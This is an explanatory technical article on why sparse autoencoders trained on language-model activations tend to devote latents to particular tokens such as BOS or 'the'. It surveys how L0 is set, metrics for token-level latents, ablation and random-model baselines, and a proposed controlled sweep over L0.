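# Why sparse autoencoders fixate on particular tokens when few latents may be active

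## Sparse autoencoders, L0 and special tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers train SAEs because a model's own neurons are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers hope that each direction in an SAE will stand for one thing. Each direction belongs to a hidden unit called a latent, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and whoever trains the SAE has to choose its value.

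Lowering L0 leaves fewer active latents to inspect on each token, and those latents tend to be easier to describe. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explained latents automatically with short token patterns, which worked best for dictionaries with many latents in total and few active at once. But some easily described latents fire on only one token, such as "the" or the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), a marker that stands before the text and contains no words. These latents are simple to explain but give a reader little information beyond the token itself. Gao and colleagues also tested how well the best single latent detects a known property such as sentiment. On that test, raising L0 helped, at least until very many latents were active.

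*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports some latents that activate only on apostrophes, full stops, "the" or newlines. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found 62 latents that fire almost exclusively on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Their standard setup allowed 64 active latents per token, which is typical of published work, so the problem can occur without an unusually small L0.

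### What the network computes

An SAE takes in an activation $x$, the list of $d$ numbers that represents one token at one point inside the language model. Usually that point is the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the two steps as

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

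The first line is the encoder, which scores $x$ against one learned direction per latent, adds a bias, and passes the scores through a function $\sigma$ that sets most of them to zero. The nonzero entries of the result, $a$, are the strengths of the active latents. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each strength by that latent's decoder direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, averaged over many tokens. Most recipes add a small term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

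Dictionaries usually have more latents than the activation has dimensions. Delisle and Tan used four times as many, and Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million latents.

Nothing in this loss refers to meaning, so it helps to distinguish latents from features. A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the language model represents, such as "this is a country". A latent may capture a feature cleanly, miss it, or blend it with others, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. Older papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both.

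### Four ways of setting L0

The early recipe uses a ReLU for $\sigma$, which zeroes negative scores, and adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert a \rVert_1$ on the sum of the strengths. The trainer chooses $\lambda$ before training and measures the resulting L0 afterwards. Because the L1 penalty grows with how strongly a latent fires, and not just with whether it fires, it pulls every active strength below its proper value.

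A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and instead keeps the K largest scores on each token, setting the rest to zero. Its L0 is therefore K for every token, regardless of how many latents the token needs.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda\lVert a \rVert_0$, which is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, and it avoids the shrinkage. The count has no useful gradient with respect to the threshold, so training approximates one using scores just above and below the threshold. Here too, L0 depends on $\lambda$, so reaching a chosen L0 requires trying different values of $\lambda$. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, needed $\lambda$ values of 0.004, 0.0018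 and 0.0008 to match SAEs with K of 16, 32 and 64 respectively on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

BatchTopK shares the budget of active latents across a batch of $n$ tokens. It keeps the $n \times K$ largest scores regardless of which tokens they belong to, so K fixes the average number of active latents per token, while individual tokens can use more or fewer. In the paper's example distribution, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch-wide ranking, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. The average on new text can then differ from K, so it is worth measuring.

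Pooling also makes tokens compete for slots. A batch of two tokens with K = 2 has four slots. Suppose the first token's best scores are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the second token's activation has the same pattern but is three times as long, so its scores are 15, 9, 6 and 3. The four largest scores are 15, 9, 6 and 5, so the long activation gets three slots and the short one gets one. TopK would have given them two each. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, object that most modern models rescale activations to a common length before each layer uses them, so the extra slots are assigned based on a quantity that has little effect on the model's computation. But they also found that removing most of the length from the score helped under ordinary TopK, where tokens don't compete, so competition within the batch accounts for only part of the effect.

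### One activation coded with three latents and with one

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C". If these four features have invented strengths of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and their directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the squared length of the activation is 25 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 39. This example also assumes an ideal dictionary, with one pure latent for each feature.

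With K = 3, the SAE keeps "country", "North America" and "noun" at full strength and loses "starts with C". The squared error is 1, or about 3% of the total. With K = 1, it keeps only "country", and the error is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, or about 36%.

L1 shrinks the strengths in the same example. With $\lambda = 2$, the best strength for a latent whose feature has strength $s$ is $s - 1$, or zero if that is negative, so the code becomes 4, 2, 1 and 0. The same three latents are active as under K = 3, but the error is 4 instead of 1.

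If "Canada" is common enough, training at K = 1 would favour a different dictionary from the ideal one. A single latent could point along the whole sum, five parts "country", three parts "North America" and so on, and reconstruct this activation with no error, which would make it in effect a latent for the word "Canada". On "France", where "Europe" and "starts with F" replace the two features that don't apply, the same latent would leave an error of 17.4, worse than the 14 from the pure "country" latent. The SAE would fit one word better but lose a latent for a property that many words share. Gao and colleagues note that, in the limit, an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 can reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own latent, but it would have no structure worth studying.

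### Tokens, context and the first position

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up a vector for each token, which depends only on the token's identity and, in some models, its position. Attention layers then copy in information from earlier tokens. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, an activation in the middle of the model usually contains information about both the current token and earlier ones.

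The last token can account for a large share of an activation. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) compared the final activations of 38,000 prompts with unigram activations, which are the activations tokens produce when preceded only by BOS. The similarity was very high at every layer and in every model tested, and the prompt's own last token often ranked near the top of the whole vocabulary. The ranking is better evidence than the raw similarity, since a few oversized dimensions can make almost any two activations look alike. The paper also found that in GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full activation.

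Context still makes activations harder for an SAE to reconstruct. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reconstruction error starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens of a sequence. This fits the idea that early activations have little context to encode.

That measurement leaves out special tokens, which mark structure such as the boundary between turns in a chat or the end of a document. The special token BOS comes before everything else in a sequence. In this kind of language model, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, so the activation of BOS at a given layer is the same in every sequence.

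The first token often has very large activation values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a single value a "massive activation" if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,000, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations occur at the first token and, in some models, also at early punctuation or at words such as "and" and "of". The same tokens tend to be attention sinks, which draw a disproportionate share of attention regardless of their meaning. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that either phenomenon can be suppressed separately without making the model worse at predicting text.

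A constant vector of any length should need only one latent, pointing in the same direction. Bussmann and colleagues found roughly this under BatchTopK, where BOS activations sat at the low end of the distribution and used very few latents. Delisle and Tan found 62 BOS latents, but in TopK SAEs, which activate 64 latents on every token. The two numbers are suggestively close, but Delisle and Tan's own explanation is that many different combinations of latents can rebuild one dominant direction equally well, and nothing in TopK favors the simple one. Consistent with this, only 3% of those latents reappeared when they retrained from a different random start. BOS can also weigh heavily in a squared-error loss, which is a separate problem from how many latents it uses.

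### Latents that need a token and a context

Many latents fall between representing a word and representing a topic, because they respond to a particular token in a particular context. Bricken and colleagues called these token-in-context features and were struck by how many they found. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer. One latent in the smallest dictionary fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" more likely to come next. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contained narrower versions, including one for machine-learning text that makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", in different contexts.

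Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionaries also had many latents that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. They said these "seemed like bugs", because they saw no obvious reason for the model to use capacity on them. Their explanation was that the model has many features for "P" in different contexts, which a small dictionary cannot tell apart and a larger one separates. On this explanation, the problem is too few latents in total. The main series of dictionaries grew in size while the L1 penalty stayed fixed, so it is poor evidence about what happens when fewer latents may be active.

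A control experiment in the same study shuffled the model's weights, destroying what the model had learned. The SAE still produced many single-token latents, including ones for "span", "file" and "nature". A latent that neatly tracks a word may therefore reflect only that word's presence in the data.

Token fixation is the tendency of a dictionary to use its latents for particular tokens rather than for properties that tokens share. The term is descriptive because the field has no settled name for this. The closest defined term is "single-token feature", which *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) defines as a latent whose activation is dominated by one vocabulary item and its variants. That term applies to individual latents, whereas token fixation concerns how a whole dictionary uses its capacity.

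Language models represent the current token, so a faithful dictionary should have some token-level latents, meaning latents whose firing can largely be predicted from the current token's identity. The latent for "the" in mathematics doesn't count as one, because it is inactive on most instances of "the". Estimates of how common token-level latents are depend heavily on the criterion used. In GPT-2 Small, 1.48% of latents meet the strict single-token criteria. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a looser test, whether 30 tokens account for more than half of a latent's total activation, and between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked latents in its various setups pass it.

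## How to measure whether latents depend on particular tokens

A latent can depend on tokens in two ways. It may be predictable, meaning that you can tell from the current token alone whether it is active. It may also be narrow, meaning that it is active on only a few different tokens. A latent for capitalised words would be predictable but broad, because it covers thousands of tokens. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose is narrow but not predictable. Token-fixated latents are both predictable and narrow, but most published scores measure only narrowness.

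### Gap ratio and lexical purity

Cho and colleagues, in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, start from the 20 strongest activations of each latent. They take these from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and their activation data, and compute two numbers:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \qquad\qquad \text{purity} = \frac{\max_t n_t}{20}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two largest activations, and $n_t$ is how many of the 20 places token $t$ fills, ignoring capitalisation and leading spaces. Their implementation also groups inflected forms such as "follow" and "following". A latent counts as single-token if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token is a complete word. They recognise a complete word by the space, or equivalent mark, that the tokenizer puts in front of it.

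An invented latent has its strongest activation, 12.0, on "river", and its second strongest is 7.8. Forms of "river" fill 13 of the 20 places, and "stream", "creek" and "lake" fill the other seven. The gap is (12.0 − 7.8) / 12.0 = 0.35 and the purity is 13 / 20 = 0.65, so the latent passes. If the second activation were 9.0, the gap would be 0.25 and the latent would fail, even though it fires on the same tokens.

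The gap compares two activations even when both belong to the same word. A latent that fired equally strongly on every "river" and on nothing else would therefore fail the test, with a purity of 1 but a gap of 0. BOS latents would fail in the same way, because the activation of BOS is the same in every sequence. They would also fail the complete-word rule, as would latents for newlines and most punctuation. The test therefore can't be used to count latents for special tokens.

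A gap of 0.3 is well within what chance can produce, although Cho and colleagues describe their thresholds as conservative. In their model of random activation profiles, the top 1% of gaps lie above 0.77. The method therefore has to rely mainly on purity and the complete-word rule to identify latents that depend on particular tokens.

Looking only at the strongest activations also hides whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". All of its top activations fall on "stop", so its purity would be 1, but it is inactive on most instances of "stop". Counting how many occurrences of the top token activate the latent exposes the difference. If "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a sample and the latent fires on 60 of them, it isn't a token-level latent.

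Another remedy is the method Gao and colleagues used to find short token patterns. For each text that activates a latent, they found the shortest ending that still activates it. They then replaced tokens in that ending with padding to see which ones matter, and added padding at the front to see whether absolute position matters. The shortest ending would be two or more tokens for the "stop" latent, but usually one for a token-level latent.

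### Concentration and entropy

A score can also use all of a latent's activity and not just its peaks. Ma and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, rank tokens by the latent's mean activation on them, requiring at least five occurrences, and keep the top 30. Writing $A_{i,t}$ for the total activation of latent $i$ on token $t$, and $T_{30}$ for those 30 tokens, the concentration is

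$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_{30}} A_{i,t}}{\sum_{t} A_{i,t}}$$

They call the dependency high when $C_i$ exceeds 0.5. If 52% of the river latent's activation fell on "river" and another 25% on 29 other words for bodies of water, $C_i$ would be 0.77. A latent with 77% of its activation on "river" alone could have the same score. $C_i$ therefore can't distinguish a latent for one word from a latent for a small family of related words, although a good dictionary should arguably contain latents of the second kind.

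Entropy avoids the fixed cut-off at 30. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compute the share $p_t$ of a latent's activation that falls on each token, and then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Related words still count as different tokens. Heap and colleagues also compute the shares only on the texts that activate the latent most, so a "don't stop" latent would look like a "stop" latent here too.

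None of these scores measures predictability. An ordinary variance-explained statistic does. It predicts the latent's activation at each position $p$ by its average $\bar{a}_{i,t(p)}$ on the token at that position, and compares the errors with those from the latent's overall average $\bar{a}_i$:

$$R_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_p \big(a_{i,p} - \bar{a}_{i,t(p)}\big)^2}{\sum_p \big(a_{i,p} - \bar{a}_i\big)^2}$$

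An $R_i$ near 1 means that the token's identity explains almost all of the variation in the latent's activation. The averages have to come from separate text, because otherwise the average for a token that occurs only once would equal its own activation and predict it perfectly. A latent for capitalised words would also have a high $R_i$, so a second measure is needed to show how few distinct tokens activate the latent.

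### Alignment with token embeddings

You can look for token latents without running any text through the model. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. If a latent's decoder direction points almost exactly along a token's embedding, the latent probably represents that token.

Cho and colleagues compute the cosine between each decoder direction and every token embedding. From the two highest cosines, $c_1$ and $c_2$, they compute a gap ratio, $(c_1 - c_2)/c_1$. They select a latent if its gap ratio is in the top 1% for that layer and $c_1$ is above 0.2, excluding latents whose best match is whitespace or a special token. They checked this method on Llama-3.1-8B, where all 2,872 selected latents fired on the expected token at least once in 4,096 sequences.

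This detector is unsuitable for counting single-token latents because its top-1% rule limits it to selecting 1% of the latents in a layer, however many of them stand for single tokens. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the limit is about 164. The paper compares eight kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the detector selects between 150 and 162 latents in six of them. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function makes little difference there, but the limit would also produce similar counts.

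The detector is also likely to miss token latents deeper in the model, where a token's representation may have moved away from its embedding. The paper finds that the alignment weakens with depth. Two spellings of a common word, such as "The" and "the", can also have similar embeddings, which would make their cosines close and the gap small.

### Inserting a token into unrelated text

The scores so far are correlational. Ma and colleagues instead intervene on the text. They wanted to know whether latents that appear to represent reasoning respond only to words that are common in reasoning, such as "wait". Their procedure for each latent is as follows:

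1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the latent has the highest mean activation in a collection of reasoning texts.
2. Take 500 passages of ordinary web text, each 64 tokens long, and record the latent's maximum activation in each.
3. Insert a few of the top tokens into 500 such passages and record the maximum again.
4. Divide the difference between the two means by the pooled standard deviation, which gives the effect size known as Cohen's $d$.

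They repeat this with eight ways of inserting the tokens, including putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the text, replacing random words, and adding two- or three-token phrases. They keep the largest effect. If the difference is statistically significant, they call a latent "token-driven" when $d$ is at least 0.8, partially token-driven when it is at least 0.5, and weakly token-driven when it is at least 0.2. They call all other latents context-dependent.

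In the main experiments, on two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained for reasoning, 45% to 90% of the tested latents responded at least weakly, and 23% to 66% showed a large effect. The results were much weaker on Gemma 2, where the average effect was below 0.3 and at most 8% of latents showed a large one. The experiments used different models, SAEs and layers, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference.

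Taking the best of eight attempts inflates the measured effect. Some of the effect may also come from the tokens' position rather than the tokens themselves, because activations are least typical at the start of a sequence. In the setup that the paper examines most closely, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, putting the tokens at the front was the best strategy for about 70% of latents. Inserting the same number of neutral tokens at the front would separate the effect of position from that of the particular tokens.

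The mean activation can also exaggerate how completely the inserted words reproduce the original response. In that setup, insertion raised the mean from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. But a minority of very large activations dominates these means, and the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

A latent that passes the insertion test may still respond to wording. Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write counterexamples for 248 of the context-dependent latents, and the model classified none of these latents as representing reasoning. One latent responded to words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, and also fired on a passage about packing china. Such a latent isn't token-level, because it needs more than one token, but it is less abstract than its activity on reasoning text suggests.

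The reverse experiment keeps the token and changes its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that share a word, in either the same sense or different senses. Recall is the share of same-sense pairs that the SAE represents as the same, and specificity is the share of different-sense pairs that it represents as different. If every latent depended only on the word, recall would be perfect and specificity would be zero. The test covers only ambiguous words that GPT-2 Small encodes as a single token, so it can't classify every latent, but it is a useful check on a dictionary as a whole.

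### How much the count depends on the definition

The number of token latents in a dictionary can change by orders of magnitude depending on the criterion. The table lists Cho and colleagues' counts for GPT-2 Small, using gap and purity. They examined 12 layers with 24,576 latents each, or 294,912 in total.

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Latents found | Percentage in the paper | Percentage of all latents |
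|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The paper's percentages divide a count over all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer, so they are 12 times too high as shares of all latents. The 364 latents that meet the standard criteria are 0.12% of the total, rather than the reported 1.48%. The first layer contains 331 of them, which is 1.35% of that layer's latents.

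The complete-word rule causes the largest drop in the table, removing 91% of the remaining latents while the gap and purity thresholds stay the same. By those two measures, the removed latents depend on tokens just as much as the ones kept, but their top tokens are word fragments or other tokens without a leading space. A count of token-fixated latents should therefore include them.

When the researchers exported the top activations again, 219 latents met the standard criteria using the top five places, and 164 did using the top ten. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 364, which comes from the older export with 20 places.

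A report that "few" or "most" latents are tied to tokens means little without the criterion, because different tests can give very different answers for the same dictionary. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the standard criteria find one single-token latent out of 24,576, but Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76% of the latents in that layer respond to at least one token presented alone after BOS. This is a weak condition, since a latent that meets it may also respond to many other tokens or fire more strongly in context.

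Ma and colleagues found high concentration in 30% to 78% of the latents they studied. For each setup, they had first chosen the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning texts and general web text. This selection favours latents for words that recur in written reasoning, so the percentages don't estimate how common high-concentration latents are in the dictionary. The percentages also depend on which reasoning texts are used. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, 30 of the 100 latents chosen with a set of mathematics problems had high concentration, compared with 73 of the 100 chosen with general questions. Only 32 latents were in both groups, so the difference reflects both the selection and the text used for scoring.

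### Whether token-level latents are errors

Even a faithful dictionary should have some token-level latents, so finding them doesn't show that the SAE has failed. Cho and colleagues tested whether single-token latents matter to the model by removing them one at a time. Wherever latent $i$ was active, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activation, $x' = x - a_i w_i$, where $a_i$ is the latent's activation strength and $w_i$ is its decoder direction. They ran the rest of the model and measured the change in the logit (the model's raw score) for the latent's token. For comparison, they removed other latents of similar activation strength from the same SAE.

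They did this at every layer for seven combinations of model and SAE, which gave 208 layer conditions. In 178 of them, removing the single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the controls, after correction for multiple tests. The result held at all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B but at only 9 of 26 layers for one set of SAEs on Gemma-3-1B.

Most of the effects were small. The median change in the logit was −0.0024 on Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, compared with −0.00006 for controls, and −0.37 on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the latent changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number latents, 38% of function-word latents, and 13% of content-noun latents.

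The choice of logit also limits what the experiment can establish. At the word "river", the model is predicting the next word, so a lower logit for "river" means the model is less likely to repeat it. Repetition is only a small part of what the model might use the word's identity for. Because these experiments select latents whose directions lie close to the token's embedding, removing one could also lower that token's logit almost automatically.

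The researchers checked this by comparing the single-token latents with other latents that had the closest available alignment to the same embedding. The single-token latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine conditions, but close matches were rare. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the comparison latents produced an average change of −1.32, compared with −1.91 for the single-token latents, so alignment accounts for a good part of the effect there.

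The ablations are reasonable evidence that many token latents carry information the model contains, but they don't settle whether a dictionary has too many token latents. Answering that would require comparing whole dictionaries to see whether latents for shared properties disappear when token latents become more common.

Results also differ between SAE families, which makes it hard to generalize. Cho and colleagues removed each token's latent and found that the token kept roughly the same rank at the same layer for 96% to 98% of the latents in Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models. This suggests that other latents held the same information. The figure was 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. The base models also differ, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the SAEs are responsible.

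Comparisons on the same model are more informative, but their results conflict. Across 627 pairs of latents matched by token, removing BatchTopK latents did more damage than removing Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents. In a smaller comparison of 142 pairs, with the same layer and dictionary width, removing JumpReLU latents did more damage than removing TopK ones. So the activation function can't explain the pattern by itself, and other details of training probably contribute. Function words showed the most variation. In the larger comparison, how far the effects spread to later layers matched between the two kinds of SAE for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of function words.

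The paper also reports that single-token latents are 46 times more common in Gemma Scope than in Llama Scope for models of similar size. Most of that gap comes from the activation-based test, which finds almost none in Llama Scope because its creators converted the SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which changed the distribution of activations. The embedding-based detector selects 0.55% of latents for Gemma-2-9B, about twice the 0.27% it selects for Llama-3.1-8B.

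Depth has a more consistent effect. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of the single-token latents are in layer 0, the first layer. Cho and colleagues explain that this layer represents token identity before attention can bring in context. If so, every latent there depends only on the current token and its position, but just 1.35% of them pass the test. The others may respond to groups of tokens or fail one of the thresholds. The strict criteria therefore identify only a small share of the latents that a token can explain.

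In Gemma-2-2B, only 3% of the latents selected by the embedding-based detector are in the first layer. But the ceiling of 1% per layer would hide a concentration like GPT-2's, so the two models may be more alike than they appear. Other measures support a link with depth. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) found that latents stay active across a text for longer in deeper layers. A word latent usually switches off at the next token, so this fits a larger share of word latents near the input. It isn't proof, because a latent for nouns would switch off just as quickly. Ma and colleagues found that concentration in Gemma-3-4B was lowest in the middle layers, so token dependence may rise again near the output.

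### A baseline from random transformers

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, a control like Bricken and colleagues' shuffled-weights experiment but on larger models. The transformers were open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The TopK SAEs had 64 times as many latents as activation dimensions, and K was 32.

They compared the trained models with several randomised versions. In some, they replaced every weight with random noise of matching scale. In others, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

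The standard scores often failed to separate the trained models from the random ones. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to judge which marked tokens had actually activated the latent. Latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Only the control with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. The random models scored well because they had latents that were easy to describe, such as those for "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks".

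Entropy did separate the trained models from the randomised ones, which had lower entropy because their latents concentrated on fewer tokens. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, while the latents in randomised models didn't become more complex in later layers. Trained models also had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, as one would hope for a feature that tokens share.

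This is probably because a random network still assigns each token a fixed vector and preserves much of it from layer to layer. An SAE can then recover the tokens even if the model has computed nothing useful. If a dictionary from a trained model has the same token entropy as one from a randomised copy, its word latents are not evidence of learned structure. If its entropy is clearly higher, the SAE has found something that the token vectors alone don't provide.

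### A controlled sweep over L0

To test whether a small L0 causes token fixation, a researcher would train SAEs that differ only in L0, keeping the model, layer, dictionary width, training text, text order and number of steps the same. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs suit this best because K sets L0 directly. K values of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 would cover a useful range. The researcher should use the same five random seeds at each value, because two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn different latents.

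Every SAE should then process the same held-out text. For each latent that still fires, the researcher would record the share of its activation that falls on its top token and how much of its activation variance token identity explains. A latent counts as fixed on a token if both measures exceed thresholds chosen in advance. The thresholds must be the same for all values of K, because percentile cutoffs computed separately for each SAE would keep the count almost constant and hide the effect of K.

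Results should be reported separately for latents whose top token is BOS, another special token, or an ordinary word. Otherwise a change in one group could be mistaken for a change in all of them. For example, Delisle and Tan's 62 BOS latents would count as 62 perfect cases of token dependence, although they don't show how the dictionary represents words. Sequence length also matters, because BOS makes up one in 128 tokens when sequences are 128 tokens long, but only one in 1,024 when they are 1,024 tokens long.

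*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that fire according to the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context. Near the beginning of a text, such a latent could look like one for BOS or a word that often comes first. Moving the same words to a later position would separate the effect of position from the effect of the token.

Lowering K also makes latents fire less often, which can distort the scores. The average latent fires on a fraction K/n of tokens, where n is the number of latents. With 16,384 latents, a million tokens would produce about 6,100 firings per latent at K = 100 but only 1,500 at K = 25. A smaller sample tends to include fewer different tokens, so entropy would fall even if the latents had not changed. Sampling the same number of firings from every latent removes this bias. The researcher should also report how many latents have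 stopped firing, since the percentage could change because other latents were lost.

It would help to report both the number of token latents and their share of the latents active on each token, because a single latent for "the" is a tiny part of the dictionary but is active every time the word appears. Repeating the sweep on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of any trend comes from the token vectors alone.

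Nobody appears to have published such a sweep. The closest is an appendix in which Cho and colleagues compared SAEs at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, all with about 18,000 latents. They removed single-token latents and measured the average change in the token's logit.

| SAE | L0 | Average change in logit | Single-token latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25 | −0.152 | 169 |
| TopK | 50 | −0.094 | 176 |
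| TopK | 75 | −0.060 | 180 |
| TopK | 100 | −0.036 | 179 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | −0.041 | 175 |
| JumpReLU | 26 | −0.039 | 172 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | −0.043 | 170 |

In TopK SAEs, removing a latent did about four times as much damage at K = 25 as at K = 100, possibly because each token latent carries more of the token's representation when fewer latents can share it. The trend is clear across the four averages but very weak across individual latents, with a rank correlation of 0.08. JumpReLU SAEs showed no trend, even though their smallest L0 was lower than any of the TopK values.

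The last column can't show whether token latents become more common. The embedding-based detector used for these counts can find at most about 184 at this width, and every SAE is already close to that limit. The dictionary could contain twice as many token latents at K = 25 without visibly changing the count.

Other experiments vary L0 but don't measure token dependence directly. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with K = 16 and K = 32 on Pythia-160M to check that their main results were stable, and report no trend in token entropy. They also tried K = 4 on a larger model, but with a much smaller dictionary, so two things changed at once. Gao and colleagues found that short token patterns fit sparser dictionaries best, but this evidence is also indirect. Those patterns can span several tokens, and they also fit well for a small dictionary with K = 512, where many latents fire almost everywhere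 and are trivial to describe. The claim that lowering L0 increases token fixation is therefore an inference from indirect results and theories of how SAEs use a limited number of active latents.

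## Why frequent words take up latents

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute token latents to the make-up of the training text. An activation resembles the unigram activation of its last token, so every occurrence of "the" gives the SAE roughly the same vector to reconstruct. A few tokens and short phrases make up much of any large text collection. In OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, many short sequences are over a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. Since the loss is averaged over tokens, an SAE can reduce it a lot by reconstructing these few frequent vectors well.

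An activation often resembles the unigram activation of its last token closely enough to identify that token. In every model tested, including Gemma 2B with its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, more than 20% of activations were closer to the unigram activation of their own last token, or of a near-identical spelling, than to any other token's. Gao and colleagues found a related pattern when they sorted latents by direction. About a quarter of the latents lay mostly within a quarter of the residual stream's dimensions, and each of these fired on the equivalent of fewer than 100 different tokens. Some of the remaining latents fired on the equivalent of up to 1,000. Token identity may therefore have partly separate directions, although the latents in the first group were not necessarily specific to a single token.

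Frequency would have little effect if a word's activations did not resemble each other. Heap and colleagues ran a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector. Word frequencies stayed the same, but the latents spread their activation over many different tokens at every layer.

The activation of "the" repeats exactly when the word comes directly after BOS, and only approximately later in a sequence. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens and sequences are 256 tokens long, the exact repeats are about 0.02% of the training data and the approximate ones are nearly 5%. Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation covers both. Leaving the first few positions out of training would remove most of the exact repeats and show how much they contribute.

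### Presenting each token alone after BOS

Dooms and Wilhelm tested their explanation mainly on a public SAE that Joseph Bloom trained for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a layer they considered deep enough for complex features to have formed. They ran the model on each token in the vocabulary, preceded only by BOS, and recorded which latents fired and how well the SAE reconstructed the activation.

More frequent tokens had lower reconstruction error and activated fewer latents. The error also fell with frequency at layers 5 and 11. Common two-token sequences showed the same trend in error, but less strongly. These results are what you would expect if the SAE has memorised common tokens, because it can reconstruct a word that has its own latent using few others, but has to build a rare word from latents that similar words share. Lower error alone would be weaker evidence, because squared error would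 also be lower if common tokens had activations with smaller norms.

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. The two groups must overlap, and the paper doesn't show the calculation behind either estimate. A small inspection by hand gave a similar result for single tokens, with nine of the first 21 latents in the SAE each representing one token, such as "told", "recipe" or "Pier". Another four each represented a group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

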